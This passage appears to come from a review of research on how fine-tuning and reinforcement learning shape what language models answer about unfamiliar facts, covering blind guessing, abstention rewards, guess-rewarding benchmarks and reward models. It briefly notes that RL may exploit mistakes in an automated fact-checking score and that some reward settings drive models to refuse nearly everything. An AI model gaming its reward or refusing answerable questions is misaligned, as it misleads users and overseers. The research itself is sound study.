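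Early stopping also requires a measure for deciding when to stop. The 2024 experiments used accuracy on factual questions of the same kind as the training data. Developers of general assistants train on many tasks at once, and Gekhman and colleagues point out that these may have different best stopping points. In one run, Kaplan and colleagues trained a model for five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions and answers. Its replies were best after the fourth epoch. By the end of training, its accuracy on facts that the base model knew well was 7.4 points below the highest level in any of their runs. A developer who watched only reply quality would have had no reason to stop early enough to avoid most of that loss.

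## What does a fine-tuned model answer when it does not know?

Forgetting makes a model lose answers it once had, but a fine-tuned model also has to reply to questions that the base model could never answer, such as where Benedict is located. It might name a county or say "I don't know". Kang and colleagues proposed that the reply resembles the targets of the unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data. They tested this by changing those targets and keeping the rest of the training the same.

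Kang and colleagues argue that unfamiliar examples are hard to fit because the base model has no link between question and answer for fine-tuning to strengthen. The model can still lower its loss by learning which answers unfamiliar questions tend to have and giving those answers to all of them. They call this an intelligent "blind guess", and hypothesise that a model learns it from unfamiliar training examples and repeats it whenever it is asked an unfamiliar question after training.

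### The best blind guess

Write D_unf for the unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data, and L(P, s) for the loss on an example with target s when the model answers according to the distribution P. The default answer distribution, P_unf, is the single distribution with the lowest total loss over those examples:

P_unf = argmin_P Σ_{i in D_unf} L(P, s_i)

The same P has to serve for every question in D_unf, so P_unf depends only on the targets.

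In SFT the loss is cross-entropy, which is −ln P(s), so a target costs more the less probable the model finds it. Suppose that a fraction f(y) of the unfamiliar examples have the target y. A fixed guess P then has an average loss of

−Σ_y f(y) ln P(y) = H(f) + KL(f ‖ P).

Here H(f) = −Σ_y f(y) ln f(y) is the entropy of the targets, which does not depend on P. KL(f ‖ P) = Σ_y f(y) ln [f(y)/P(y)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P is from f. It is never negative and is zero only when P equals f. The best blind guess is therefore P_unf = f, which gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar targets. Its average loss is H(f).

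Suppose half of the unfamiliar targets on a multiple-choice test are B and half are C. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over A, B, C and D has a loss of ln 4 = 1.39 per unfamiliar example. Giving B and C 50% each lowers this to ln 2 = 0.69. Strongly favoring one of the two letters is worse than splitting evenly between them, since 90% on B and 10% on C gives a loss of 1.20.

If every unfamiliar target is "I don't know", the targets have zero entropy, so the loss can fall to zero. When the targets are true answers to trivia questions, nearly every one is different. With 1,000 different targets, the best blind guess gives a loss of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 per example, and the model can go lower only by memorising individual answers.

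To reach zero loss on the "I don't know" targets and still answer familiar questions, the model must be able to tell unfamiliar questions from familiar ones. The hypothesis therefore assumes that fine-tuning can use some internal signal of familiarity.

Leo Gao also argued in 2021 that the model guesses, but from its own prior beliefs about whatever the demonstrator knew. In the account described here, the guess comes from the fine-tuning targets, so a developer can change it by rewriting those targets.

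### Changing the letters

Kang and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 2 7B with LoRA. For multiple-choice questions, they trained on one part of MMLU and tested on another, and they balanced the training data equally between familiar and unfamiliar questions.

The experiment used two training sets. In the balanced set, the targets were evenly spread over the four letters for both familiar and unfamiliar questions. In the skewed set, the familiar targets were still evenly spread, but half of the unfamiliar targets were B and the other half were C.

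On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became more unfamiliar, the model trained on the balanced set moved towards 25% for each letter, and the model trained on the skewed set moved towards 50% B and 50% C. The researchers plotted the test questions separately by correct letter. Without this separation, a model that answered everything correctly would also average 25% per letter on a balanced test. The separate plots also show how the model trained on the skewed set answers when the correct letter is A or D.

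The result for the balanced set is weak evidence, because a model with no idea of the answer should spread its predictions evenly anyway. A preference for B and C can only come from the training data, but it could come from the whole set rather than from the unfamiliar examples alone. In the skewed set, the familiar half contributes 12.5% to each letter and the unfamiliar half contributes 25% each to B and C, so overall B and C make up 37.5% each and A and D 12.5% each. A model that had learned only these overall frequencies would move towards 37.5% each for B and C, not 50%, and would have a loss of 0.98 on the unfamiliar examples instead of 0.69. Kang and colleagues describe the predictions as approaching 50% but give no figures, so the reader has to judge from a plot how clearly they exceed 37.5%.

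The averages also cannot distinguish a model that gives B and C 50% each on every question, as the hypothesis predicts, from one that gives B nearly 100% on half of the questions and C nearly 100% on the rest. The plots include error bars for the spread between questions, but the paper does not discuss them.

### Moving the "I don't know" labels

The experiments on TriviaQA, with its short free-form answers, separate the explanations better. Kang and colleagues trained on three versions of the same data:

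| Training set | Targets for familiar questions | Targets for unfamiliar questions | Replies as test questions became more unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | True answer | True answer | More and more wrong answers |
| Matched labels | True answer | "I don't know" | More and more "I don't know" |
| Random labels | Some "I don't know", the rest true answers | Some "I don't know", the rest true answers | No change with unfamiliarity |

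The sets with matched and random labels contained the same number of "I don't know" targets, but in the random set the researchers assigned them without regard to how familiar the questions were. They report that the predictions of the model trained on random labels did not vary with unfamiliarity. This presumably refers to how often the model said "I don't know", since no choice of labels could keep its accuracy constant on questions the base model fails.

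The success of the matched labels depends on which questions are labeled "I don't know." The comparison with random labels rules out two simpler explanations. One is that a model answers "I don't know" more often when the phrase appears more often in training, but it appeared equally often for both models. The other is that the model can already detect its own uncertainty and only needs to learn that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply. Random labels should then have worked about as well, because they also teach the phrase, but they did not.

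This happens because fine-tuning minimizes the loss on the target answers. If 40% of the targets are "I don't know", placed at random, familiarity doesn't help predict which questions have that target, so the best the model can do is answer any new question with "I don't know" 40% of the time. If those targets are placed on the unfamiliar questions instead, the model can reach a much lower loss by using whatever internal signal separates familiar questions from unfamiliar ones.

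The control is an imperfect test of the model's own sense of uncertainty, because random labeling assigns "I don't know" to many questions the model can answer. This might train the model out of using the phrase appropriately. A model that saw only a handful of such labels might behave differently.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Kang and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA experiments with Mistral 7B and found the same pattern. They also found that models trained on rewards instead of targets move towards a default answer.

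### Ordinary networks also fall back on a constant

Before the language-model experiments, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar tendency in image and text classifiers. In most of its experiments, predictions moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data, rather than becoming erratic and overconfident as researchers commonly expect. This constant was close to the "optimal constant solution", the best prediction a network could make without seeing its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the optimal constant solution is the frequency of each label in the training data, by the same derivation as for P_unf.

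Researchers tested networks on eight datasets, including photographs with added noise, sketches of objects that the network had seen only in photographs, and product reviews by new customers. For each dataset, they measured how easily a simple classifier could tell the test inputs from the training inputs, and how far the network's predictions were from the optimal constant. The easier it was to tell the test inputs from the training inputs, the closer the predictions generally were to the constant.

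The researchers also looked for the cause inside several image networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. After training, the weights respond mainly to patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input contains fewer of these patterns, so its signal gets weaker from layer to layer, and the biases determine more and more of the output. The researchers calculated what a network would produce if the signal at a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the optimal constant.

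There were exceptions. Handwritten digits altered to fool the network produced a stronger signal than normal digits, and predictions further from the constant. Another network, which estimated ages from photographs, made predictions closer to the constant when the photographs were blurred, but further from it when they contained speckled noise. It predicted higher ages for the speckled faces, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An input can therefore be very unlike the training data and still contain something that the network reacts to strongly. The same may happen with language. When Gemma 2 9B favoured BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58 bus, its answer looked much more like a reaction to a familiar name than a blind guess.

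As with the trivia labels, the training target determined whether the fallback was cautious. In a task with ten image classes, a correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer scored −4, and abstaining scored 0. The researchers trained one network to predict the score of each option. If it ignores the image, its best prediction for any class is the average score, 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, which is worse than the 0 for abstaining, so this network abstained more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier trained only to name the correct class almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data.

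Pretraining changes which examples determine a model's default prediction. Kang and colleagues point out that an ordinary network starts with no knowledge, so its default reflects the whole training set. A fine-tuned language model starts with knowledge that helps with some of its training examples, and its default reflects the others. In the skewed MMLU experiment, a default based on the whole training set would give B a probability of 37.5%, while one based only on the unfamiliar examples would give it 50%.

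Pretraining also changes what makes an input unfamiliar. A trivia question can be unfamiliar even if it looks just like a familiar one, unlike a noisy photograph, which looks different from the training photographs. Kang and colleagues studied only the outputs of Llama 2 and Mistral, so it is unclear whether the signal weakens similarly in language models.

### Blind guesses come before knowledge

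*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that language models first learn the frequencies of answers. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The main model had 44 million parameters, not counting its embeddings (the numbers that represent each token). Each person appeared in many differently worded biographies, and the researchers measured the loss on the words that gave the attributes.

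A model that knows how common each university is, but not who attended which, can reach a loss no lower than the entropy of the university distribution, H(f) in the derivation above. The models reached this loss very early in training and stayed there for a long time before they started to learn facts about individuals. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people.

This supports the part of the hypothesis about training, although the models were tiny and the experiment concerned pretraining. The results gave less support to the part about new questions. Zucchet and colleagues also tested the models on people who were not in the training data, for whom the best prediction is still the general frequency of each attribute. But as soon as the models began to learn facts about the people in the training data, they stopped predicting those frequencies for unfamiliar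 people and became confident in specific wrong answers. They were less confident about unfamiliar people than about those they had learned about, but still far too confident.

One difference between the experiments may explain the conflict. Zucchet and colleagues trained their models on each person often enough that the models eventually learned about all of them. After that, the general frequencies were no longer the best answer for any training example, so training no longer taught the models to use them. The fine-tuned models of Kang and colleagues presumably still had many unfamiliar examples that they had not memorised.

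If this explanation is right, a model's default answer should depend on how long it trains. A model trained on true answers should make blind guesses at first, then shift towards confident, specific errors as it memorises the unfamiliar targets. If the targets are "I don't know" instead, the default should not shift, because the blind guess already fits them perfectly. Comparing models at early stopping and at convergence would test this, but Kang and colleagues do not report how the default changes during training.

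### How literally do models copy?

A model can reuse a letter or the phrase "I don't know" across questions, but most answers are specific to one question. If a model trained on true trivia answers followed P_unf literally, it would respond to an unfamiliar question with a random draw from the unfamiliar training answers, so a question about a river might get the title of a film. Kang and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA replies only into correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", so their results do not show what the wrong answers were like.

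A more realistic version would let the guess depend on the kind of question. The question usually makes clear whether the answer should be a river or a film, even when that answer is unfamiliar. The models of Zucchet and colleagues seemed to work this way in their earliest phase of training, when they attended little to a person's name and more to the words that indicated the type of attribute.

Longer answers suggest the same. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to state the premise of a film or book, using the first sentence of its Wikipedia article as the target. When they asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, the model replied that Sam is a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a little boy named Jimmy. The answer has the form and specific detail of a plot summary, but the model made it up.

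A model can also pick up a word from one training text and use it when writing about other subjects. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied this with 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords for a colour, place, job or food. One text contains strange statements about hurricanes and ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion. The researchers inserted one text at a time into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data, then had the model complete other sentences. After training on the hurricane text, the model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion. It also described sand and human skin as vermilion.

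They call this effect priming, and measure it by how many times more probable the keyword becomes in unrelated sentences on the same theme:

priming score = average of (probability after training / probability before training)

The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was in its own text. Keywords that the model had given a probability below about 1 in 1,000 before training tended to cause priming, while more probable ones caused little. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. In a test where the text appeared in only one of every 20 batches, three presentations were enough to produce the pattern.

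To check whether surprise was the cause, the researchers then took the 48 texts with the strongest priming and added intermediate statements that made the keyword less surprising. This reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the Gemma and Llama models, which still learned the original text.

Priming was much weaker across themes, so a colour rarely spread to sentences about jobs or countries. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the model guessed from the kind of question and most of its recent training on colours came from a single surprising text. But the model could already give the colour of sand, and Sun and colleagues note that the keyword displaced answers to which it had assigned very high probability, so priming is closer to forgetting than to fabrication. The priming score can also exaggerate the effect, since a word whose probability rises from one in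 a million to one in ten thousand scores 100 but would still hardly ever appear.

The mechanism behind priming is unknown. In PaLM 2, priming increased along with memorisation of the text, which suggested that priming was a side effect of the large change needed to learn a surprising word. In Llama and Gemma, priming and memorisation did not increase together.

In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) found signs that models learn to reuse complete training answers. Ren fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen 1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with preferred replies, and tracked the probability of various replies to the same prompt. The probability of the prompt's own target rose throughout training. Paraphrases of the target and a good reply to a prompt outside the training set became more probable at first, then less. But the target of a different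 training prompt kept becoming more probable, even though it made no sense as a reply.

Ren explains this by working out how one training step on a prompt and its target changes the probability of any other reply. The size of the change depends on how far the model's current prediction is from the target and how similarly the network processes the two prompt-and-reply pairs. Training pushes up the probability of replies similar to the target, but it also pushes down the probability of every reply other than the target, because probabilities must sum to one. As the model comes to fit the target, the upward push weakens, and paraphrases start to lose probability. The target of another training prompt keeps gaining probability because the model also trains on it with its own prompt.

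Ren hypothesizes that this explains one type of hallucination, in which a model uses a phrase from one context in another where it is wrong. The result also fits the idea that a model learns the frequencies of its training targets, since replies from the training data gained probability and a comparable reply from outside it eventually lost some. However, Ren did not sort the prompts by familiarity. A rise in the probability of a long reply is also weak evidence of what the model will write, because that probability is extremely small to begin with.

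The evidence that models copy the form of an answer, including a stock reply such as "I don't know", is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they copy specific content. Models do reuse specific words from training, but the clearest demonstration required repeated training on one very surprising text.

### Newer models and other tasks

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the hypothesis on newer models. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B on about 3,500 general instructions with answers written by volunteers. In one version, they first removed the claims in each answer that the base model could not consistently recall, and allowed a refusal as the target answer if too little was left.

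They then asked for biographies of 500 people. Qwen refused 4 of these requests after standard training and 252 after training on the rewritten answers. Almost all of the 252 were about people on whom the standard model had made false claims. This is to be expected if a model's treatment of unfamiliar questions follows its unfamiliar training examples. It also extends the result of Kang and colleagues, who always took their test questions from the same task as the training data. Here, training on general instructions changed how the model responded to requests for biographies.

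But Becker and colleagues did not vary the unfamiliar targets to see whether the replies would change to match, as the MMLU and TriviaQA experiments did. They also removed claims and added refusals at the same time, so the increase in refusals cannot be attributed to the refusal targets alone.

*Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) gave earlier support to the general worry by testing John Schulman's concern about training small models on the output of larger ones. Models fine-tuned on answers from larger models gave more wrong answers to new questions. The paper counted all wrong answers together, so the increase could reflect forgetting, fabrication or both.

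The direct evidence that replies move towards P_unf comes mainly from two 7-billion-parameter models, both trained with LoRA at rank 16, which limits how much fine-tuning can change the model. If this limit makes individual answers harder to memorise, it could also make a model rely more on a blind guess. Repeating the random-label experiment with full fine-tuning on a larger model would show whether the default depends on LoRA or the small model size.

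Partly familiar questions are harder to account for, because P_unf describes only what happens when the model has nothing to go on. A natural extension would be a weighted average,

P(y | x) = w(x) × P_base(y | x) + (1 − w(x)) × P_unf(y),

where P_base is what the base model would answer and the weight w(x) falls from 1 to 0 as question x becomes less familiar. The gradual shifts in the plots are compatible with this formula. They are equally compatible with an abrupt switch that happens at a different point for each question, since averaging over many questions would smooth it out. For a question that the base model gets right in half of its attempts, the first possibility means a mixture of correct answers and "I don't know" on repeated asking, while the second means nearly always getting one or the other.

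## Does the same happen when a model is trained on rewards?

A model trained by reinforcement learning (RL) also falls back on a default answer, but the rewards determine what that answer is. The model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Because RL has no target answers to imitate, the best blind guess, P_unf, is whatever earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions.

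This makes the default more extreme than in SFT, where the best blind guess matches the frequencies of the targets. If the correct letter is B for 60% of the unfamiliar questions on a multiple-choice test and C for the other 40%, a model that gets a point for each right answer does best by choosing B every time. If abstaining has a higher expected reward than any guess, the model does best by always abstaining.

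### When a blind guess pays

Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. With four options, a blind guess earns on average

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75.

In one version of the experiment, the model also lost 3 points for abstaining, so guessing was the better choice. In the other, it got 0 points for abstaining, so abstaining was better.

The same sum shows how confident a model should be before it answers. If it has a probability p of being right, answering earns

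2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3.

When abstaining earns 0, answering pays only if p is above 60%. When abstaining costs 3, answering pays at any p above zero. For other rewards, the break-even confidence is

p* = (r_abstain − r_wrong) / (r_right − r_wrong).

Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, under two reward functions, only one of which penalised abstaining. The model could abstain by choosing an added fifth option, E, on MMLU, or by replying "I don't know" on TriviaQA. Under both reward functions, it favoured the right answer on familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, it guessed more often if abstaining was penalised and abstained more often if it was not. It learned to guess even on TriviaQA, where a guess that is right 1% of the time earns −2.95 on average, barely better than the −3 for abstaining.

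This matches the predicted defaults, but it is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than the supervised experiments, because they changed only the unfamiliar targets, while the new reward applied to every question. A model that estimated its chance of being right on each question and abstained when that chance was below 60% would produce nearly the same plots.

Before RL began, Kang and colleagues had also fine-tuned the models to abstain half of the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA. RL can only reinforce replies that a model sometimes produces, so the experiment does not show that a model would learn to abstain without this fine-tuning.

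### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which makes the break-even confidence zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that with this scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined worked this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less for "I don't know" than for a fair answer containing made-up facts. *Nature* published a version of the paper in May 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

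They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t, and that a right answer should earn 1 point, "I don't know" should earn 0, and a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" exactly when p is above t. A threshold of 60% gives a penalty of 1.5, the same ratio of penalty to reward as the 3 and 2 points used by Kang and colleagues, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. For 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. Because the threshold is part of the question, one model could learn to answer more or less readily depending on the threshold stated, whereas the rewards of Kang and colleagues train a model for a single threshold.

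The paper also argues that base models will fabricate even if their training text contains no errors, because some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model whose probabilities match the text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training has to remove these errors, but right-or-wrong scoring doesn't reward the model for replacing them with "I don't know".

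It is less clear how much the benchmarks are to blame. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the paper, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. A benchmark influences a model only through developers, who use benchmark scores to choose training methods. But when developers use right-or-wrong scoring as the reward in RL, the argument applies directly.

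### Does reinforcement learning reduce abstention?

The same happens with right-or-wrong rewards. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 otherwise. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as problems missing a necessary number. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterwards. After training, none of the four models refused more than 16% of the questions in any of three such tests.

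Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those, which raised the same model's refusal rate on the word problems to 85%. The model also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, although its training contained only mathematics. Its accuracy on ordinary school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. The 99% is hard to interpret because they did not test the models on answerable factual questions, and a model that refused nearly all factual questions would score just as well.

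In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied questions that do have answers. They used GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a right answer scores +1 and everything else scores −1, the model learns nothing from a group of only wrong answers and abstentions, since they all score the same. In a group that includes a right answer, abstentions score below average and become rarer, so this reward never makes abstention more common. If abstaining scores 0 instead, abstentions score above average in a group that otherwise contains only wrong answers, and they become more common.

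They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions. Without access to documents, the original model answered 40.1% of the test questions correctly and abstained on about 15%. The right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy to 42.8% and removed abstention entirely, so the other 57.2% of answers were wrong. The three-level reward gave 38.7% right, 16.3% wrong and 45% abstentions. In a version where the model could consult retrieved documents, the researchers picked out questions that almost no method answered correctly. The model trained with three levels abstained on 84.5% of these, while the one trained with two got nearly all of them wrong. (These wrong answers may include forgetting as well as fabrication, because the scoring does not separate them.)

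They also varied the reward for abstaining, as did Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, who trained two small models on four-option medical exam questions. Both studies gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the formula above predicts how cautious each model should be:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Abstentions, Llama 3.1 8B (Wei and colleagues) | Abstentions, Granite 3.3 2B (Jha and colleagues) | Abstentions, Qwen 3 4B (Jha and colleagues) |
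|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | not tested | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 78.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | not tested | 100% | 41.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | not tested | not tested |

All three models abstained more often as the reward for abstaining rose. Neither small model abstained when that reward was −0.5, the average reward for a blind guess among four options.

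The large difference between Granite and Qwen probably reflects their overall accuracy. Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen 67.5%, so always answering would earn them an average of −0.06 and 0.35 per question. At the setting where abstaining earns 0.3, Granite would therefore score higher by always abstaining than by always answering, while Qwen would score higher by always answering, even if neither could tell easy questions from hard ones. Qwen could tell them apart to some extent, since 82% of the answers it still gave at that setting were right. The test had only about 100 questions, so these figures are rough.

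A reward for abstaining can therefore make abstention a model's default for all questions, including those it could have answered. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports an extreme case with search agents, which look up information before they answer. In RL from scratch, a refusal reward of just 0.05 led the agents to refuse 99.9% of the time.

RL can also fail to produce any abstention. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained 0.03% of the time before RL and never after it, even though abstaining earned a higher reward (−0.25) than a wrong answer. The model abstained so rarely that RL had almost no abstentions to reinforce. When Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite with "I don't know" as the target for a random 30% of the questions, then applied RL with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, it abstained on 39% of the problems. This suggests that the head start Kang and colleagues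 gave their models mattered.

### Rewards that depend on what the model knows

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried to keep a model from abstaining on questions it could learn to answer. It found that early in training with the three-level reward, most of the groups that changed how often the model abstained contained wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. Abstaining scores above average in every such group, so the model quickly learns to abstain more, even on questions it could learn to answer. In one run the model soon abstained on everything, so all the answers in each group earned the same reward and learning stopped.

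KARL instead bases the reward for each question on the group of sampled answers. A wrong answer always earns −1. Abstaining earns −1 if at least one sampled answer is right, since the question then counts as solvable, and +1 if none is. This check resembles SliCK's rule that a single correct answer makes a fact Known, but KARL repeats it during training, so it reflects changes in what the model can answer.

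Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the new reward and the other half use a simple right-or-wrong reward, which encourages the model to attempt answers. In the second, all questions use the new reward. The mixture matters because a model given only right-or-wrong rewards in the first stage stopped abstaining and never started again.

Gao and colleagues trained two models on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. Each cell below gives the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers on held-out questions.

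| Training | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt that allows abstaining | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 63.0 |
| Three-level reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

KARL cut Llama's wrong answers by 38.6 percentage points and raised its right answers by 4. On three other datasets, wrong answers fell by 7 to 34 points, while right answers changed by −3.7 to +1.9 points.

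Whether KARL is better than the three-level reward depends on the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a right one. With Llama, KARL gave 7.8 percentage points more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones, so it is better if the penalty is less than 1.5 times the credit. With Qwen, it gave 14.4 percentage points more right answers but 19.1 more wrong ones, so the penalty would have to be less than about 0.75 times the credit. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models on a combined reliability score, but if a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, Qwen does better with the three-level reward (6.8 against 2.1).

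KARL produces more wrong answers partly because its reward makes answering worthwhile at a lower chance of being right than the three-level reward does. Suppose the model samples eight responses to a question, and seven of them attempt an answer. The eighth then earns about the same by answering as by abstaining when its chance of being right is around 20%. Under the three-level reward, the break-even point is 50%. Some of KARL's extra right answers may therefore come from answering more often rather than from a better sense of what the model knows.

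### Rewarding a right answer can reinforce false statements

Current models often write out their reasoning before answering, and the usual rewards depend only on the final answer. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, asked what happens to false statements in this reasoning. A model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and finish with the right answer. The reward then reinforces the whole text, including the false statement.

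They trained six open models with GRPO on trivia questions or questions about a set of stories, and collected false statements from reasoning that had led to right answers. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and tested how often the model chose the false option before and after that point in training. The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 for false statements about questions outside the training set. On the trivia questions, the rate rose almost exactly as much for statements the model had retracted as for those it had not.

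The effect was strongest on hard questions. GRPO may be the cause, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When a share p of the group's answers is right, each right answer gets a weight of √((1 − p)/p). In a group of eight, a single right answer gets a weight of 2.65, but if seven are right, each gets 0.38. GRPO therefore most strongly reinforces a rare right answer to an unfamiliar question, along with any false statements that preceded it.

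When Atmakuru and Goyal offered "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after training had reinforced the false statement. So rewarding right answers not only removes the incentive to abstain but can also make the model more likely to accept its own fabrications. This was a multiple-choice test, though, and the researchers do not claim that the models' free answers would contain these statements equally often.

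### Reward models have defaults too

All of these rewards require someone to check the answers. That is easy for trivia but takes a lot of work for a biography with dozens of claims, so developers often train a reward model to predict the score. The reward model is usually a fine-tuned language model, so it too has to score claims that are unfamiliar to it.

To test what reward models do in that situation, Kang and colleagues trained them on MMLU and TriviaQA to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In the training data, half of the answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in one version of the data and all incorrect in the other. As test questions became less familiar, the predictions moved towards 1 in the version with correct answers and towards 0 in the version with incorrect ones, whether or not the answer being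 judged was right.

A reward model does more harm by overrating unfamiliar answers than by underrating them. Suppose each true claim in a biography scores 2 points, each false claim loses 3, and each omitted claim scores 0. If 20% of a language model's claims about obscure people are true, each claim should score 2 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.8 = −2 on average, and the model should learn to omit them. A reward model that accepts 90% of these claims as true would give each one 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = +1.5 on average, so RL would teach the language model to fabricate more. A reward model that rejects nearly all of them would also reject true ones, but the reader would only miss some correct details.

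To make a reward model err towards low scores, which they call a conservative reward model, Kang and colleagues used four steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model to do the task, such as writing short biographies. (A prompt with a few solved examples also works.)
2. Have this model respond to many prompts.
3. Label the responses with their true rewards.
4. Train the reward model on the labelled responses, starting from the same base model.

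This works because the writer and the reward model begin with the same knowledge. Claims the reward model cannot judge are mostly ones the writer had no basis for, so they are mostly false. The reward model therefore learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores, without anyone identifying which claims are unfamiliar.

For comparison, Kang and colleagues trained a standard reward model on responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Because GPT-3.5 is a stronger model than Llama 2 7B, its responses can include true facts that are unfamiliar to Llama 2 7B. High scores on these facts train the reward model to score unfamiliar claims highly, whether or not they are true.

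The researchers labelled 10,000 responses for each reward model with FActScore, an automated system that splits a text into atomic claims and checks each against retrieved sources. It was too slow and expensive to score every answer during RL. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries, and continued with RL using one reward model or the other. On new prompts, the average share of true claims was:

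| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| RL with the standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| RL with the conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The conservative version produced about as many true claims as the standard version, and at least as many as SFT, but far fewer false ones, so its gain did not come simply from writing less. After SFT, the model wrote that the film *The Whales of August* is set in the "fictional town of Eastport, Maine", and named the two elderly sisters and the actresses who played them. After RL with the conservative reward model, it wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine.

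The comparison does not isolate the effect of the default, because the two reward models were also trained on text from different sources. During RL, they scored text by Llama 2 7B, which resembled the conservative model's training data more than the standard model's. That alone could have made the conservative model more accurate. The standard model did greatly overestimate rewards for unfamiliar prompts, as the hypothesis predicts, but a cleaner test would train both models on Llama's responses and change only the scores of the unfamiliar ones. FActScore also produced both the training labels and the final results, so RL may have exploited some of its mistakes.

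Other work confirms that the choice of reward matters for long answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) found that a reward based on checking answers against retrieved documents reduced hallucination and led models to abstain when unsure, while a reward based on a language model's judgement of general quality increased hallucination in long answers. Later training can also make models refuse more often. Becker and colleagues found that refusals rose in OLMo 3 7B after preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

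## Why does learning unfamiliar facts damage facts the model already knew?

Fine-tuning a language model on the locations of obscure towns can make it name the wrong country for a city it used to place correctly, even if the fine-tuning data never mentioned that city. Researchers have offered three explanations: the model picks up a bad answering habit, it runs out of capacity to store facts, or the new facts interfere with similar stored facts. Interference has the best support as an explanation for the damage that builds up as the model memorises new facts. Some of the damage early in training probably occurs instead because the model starts to rely more on the type of question and less on the name in it.

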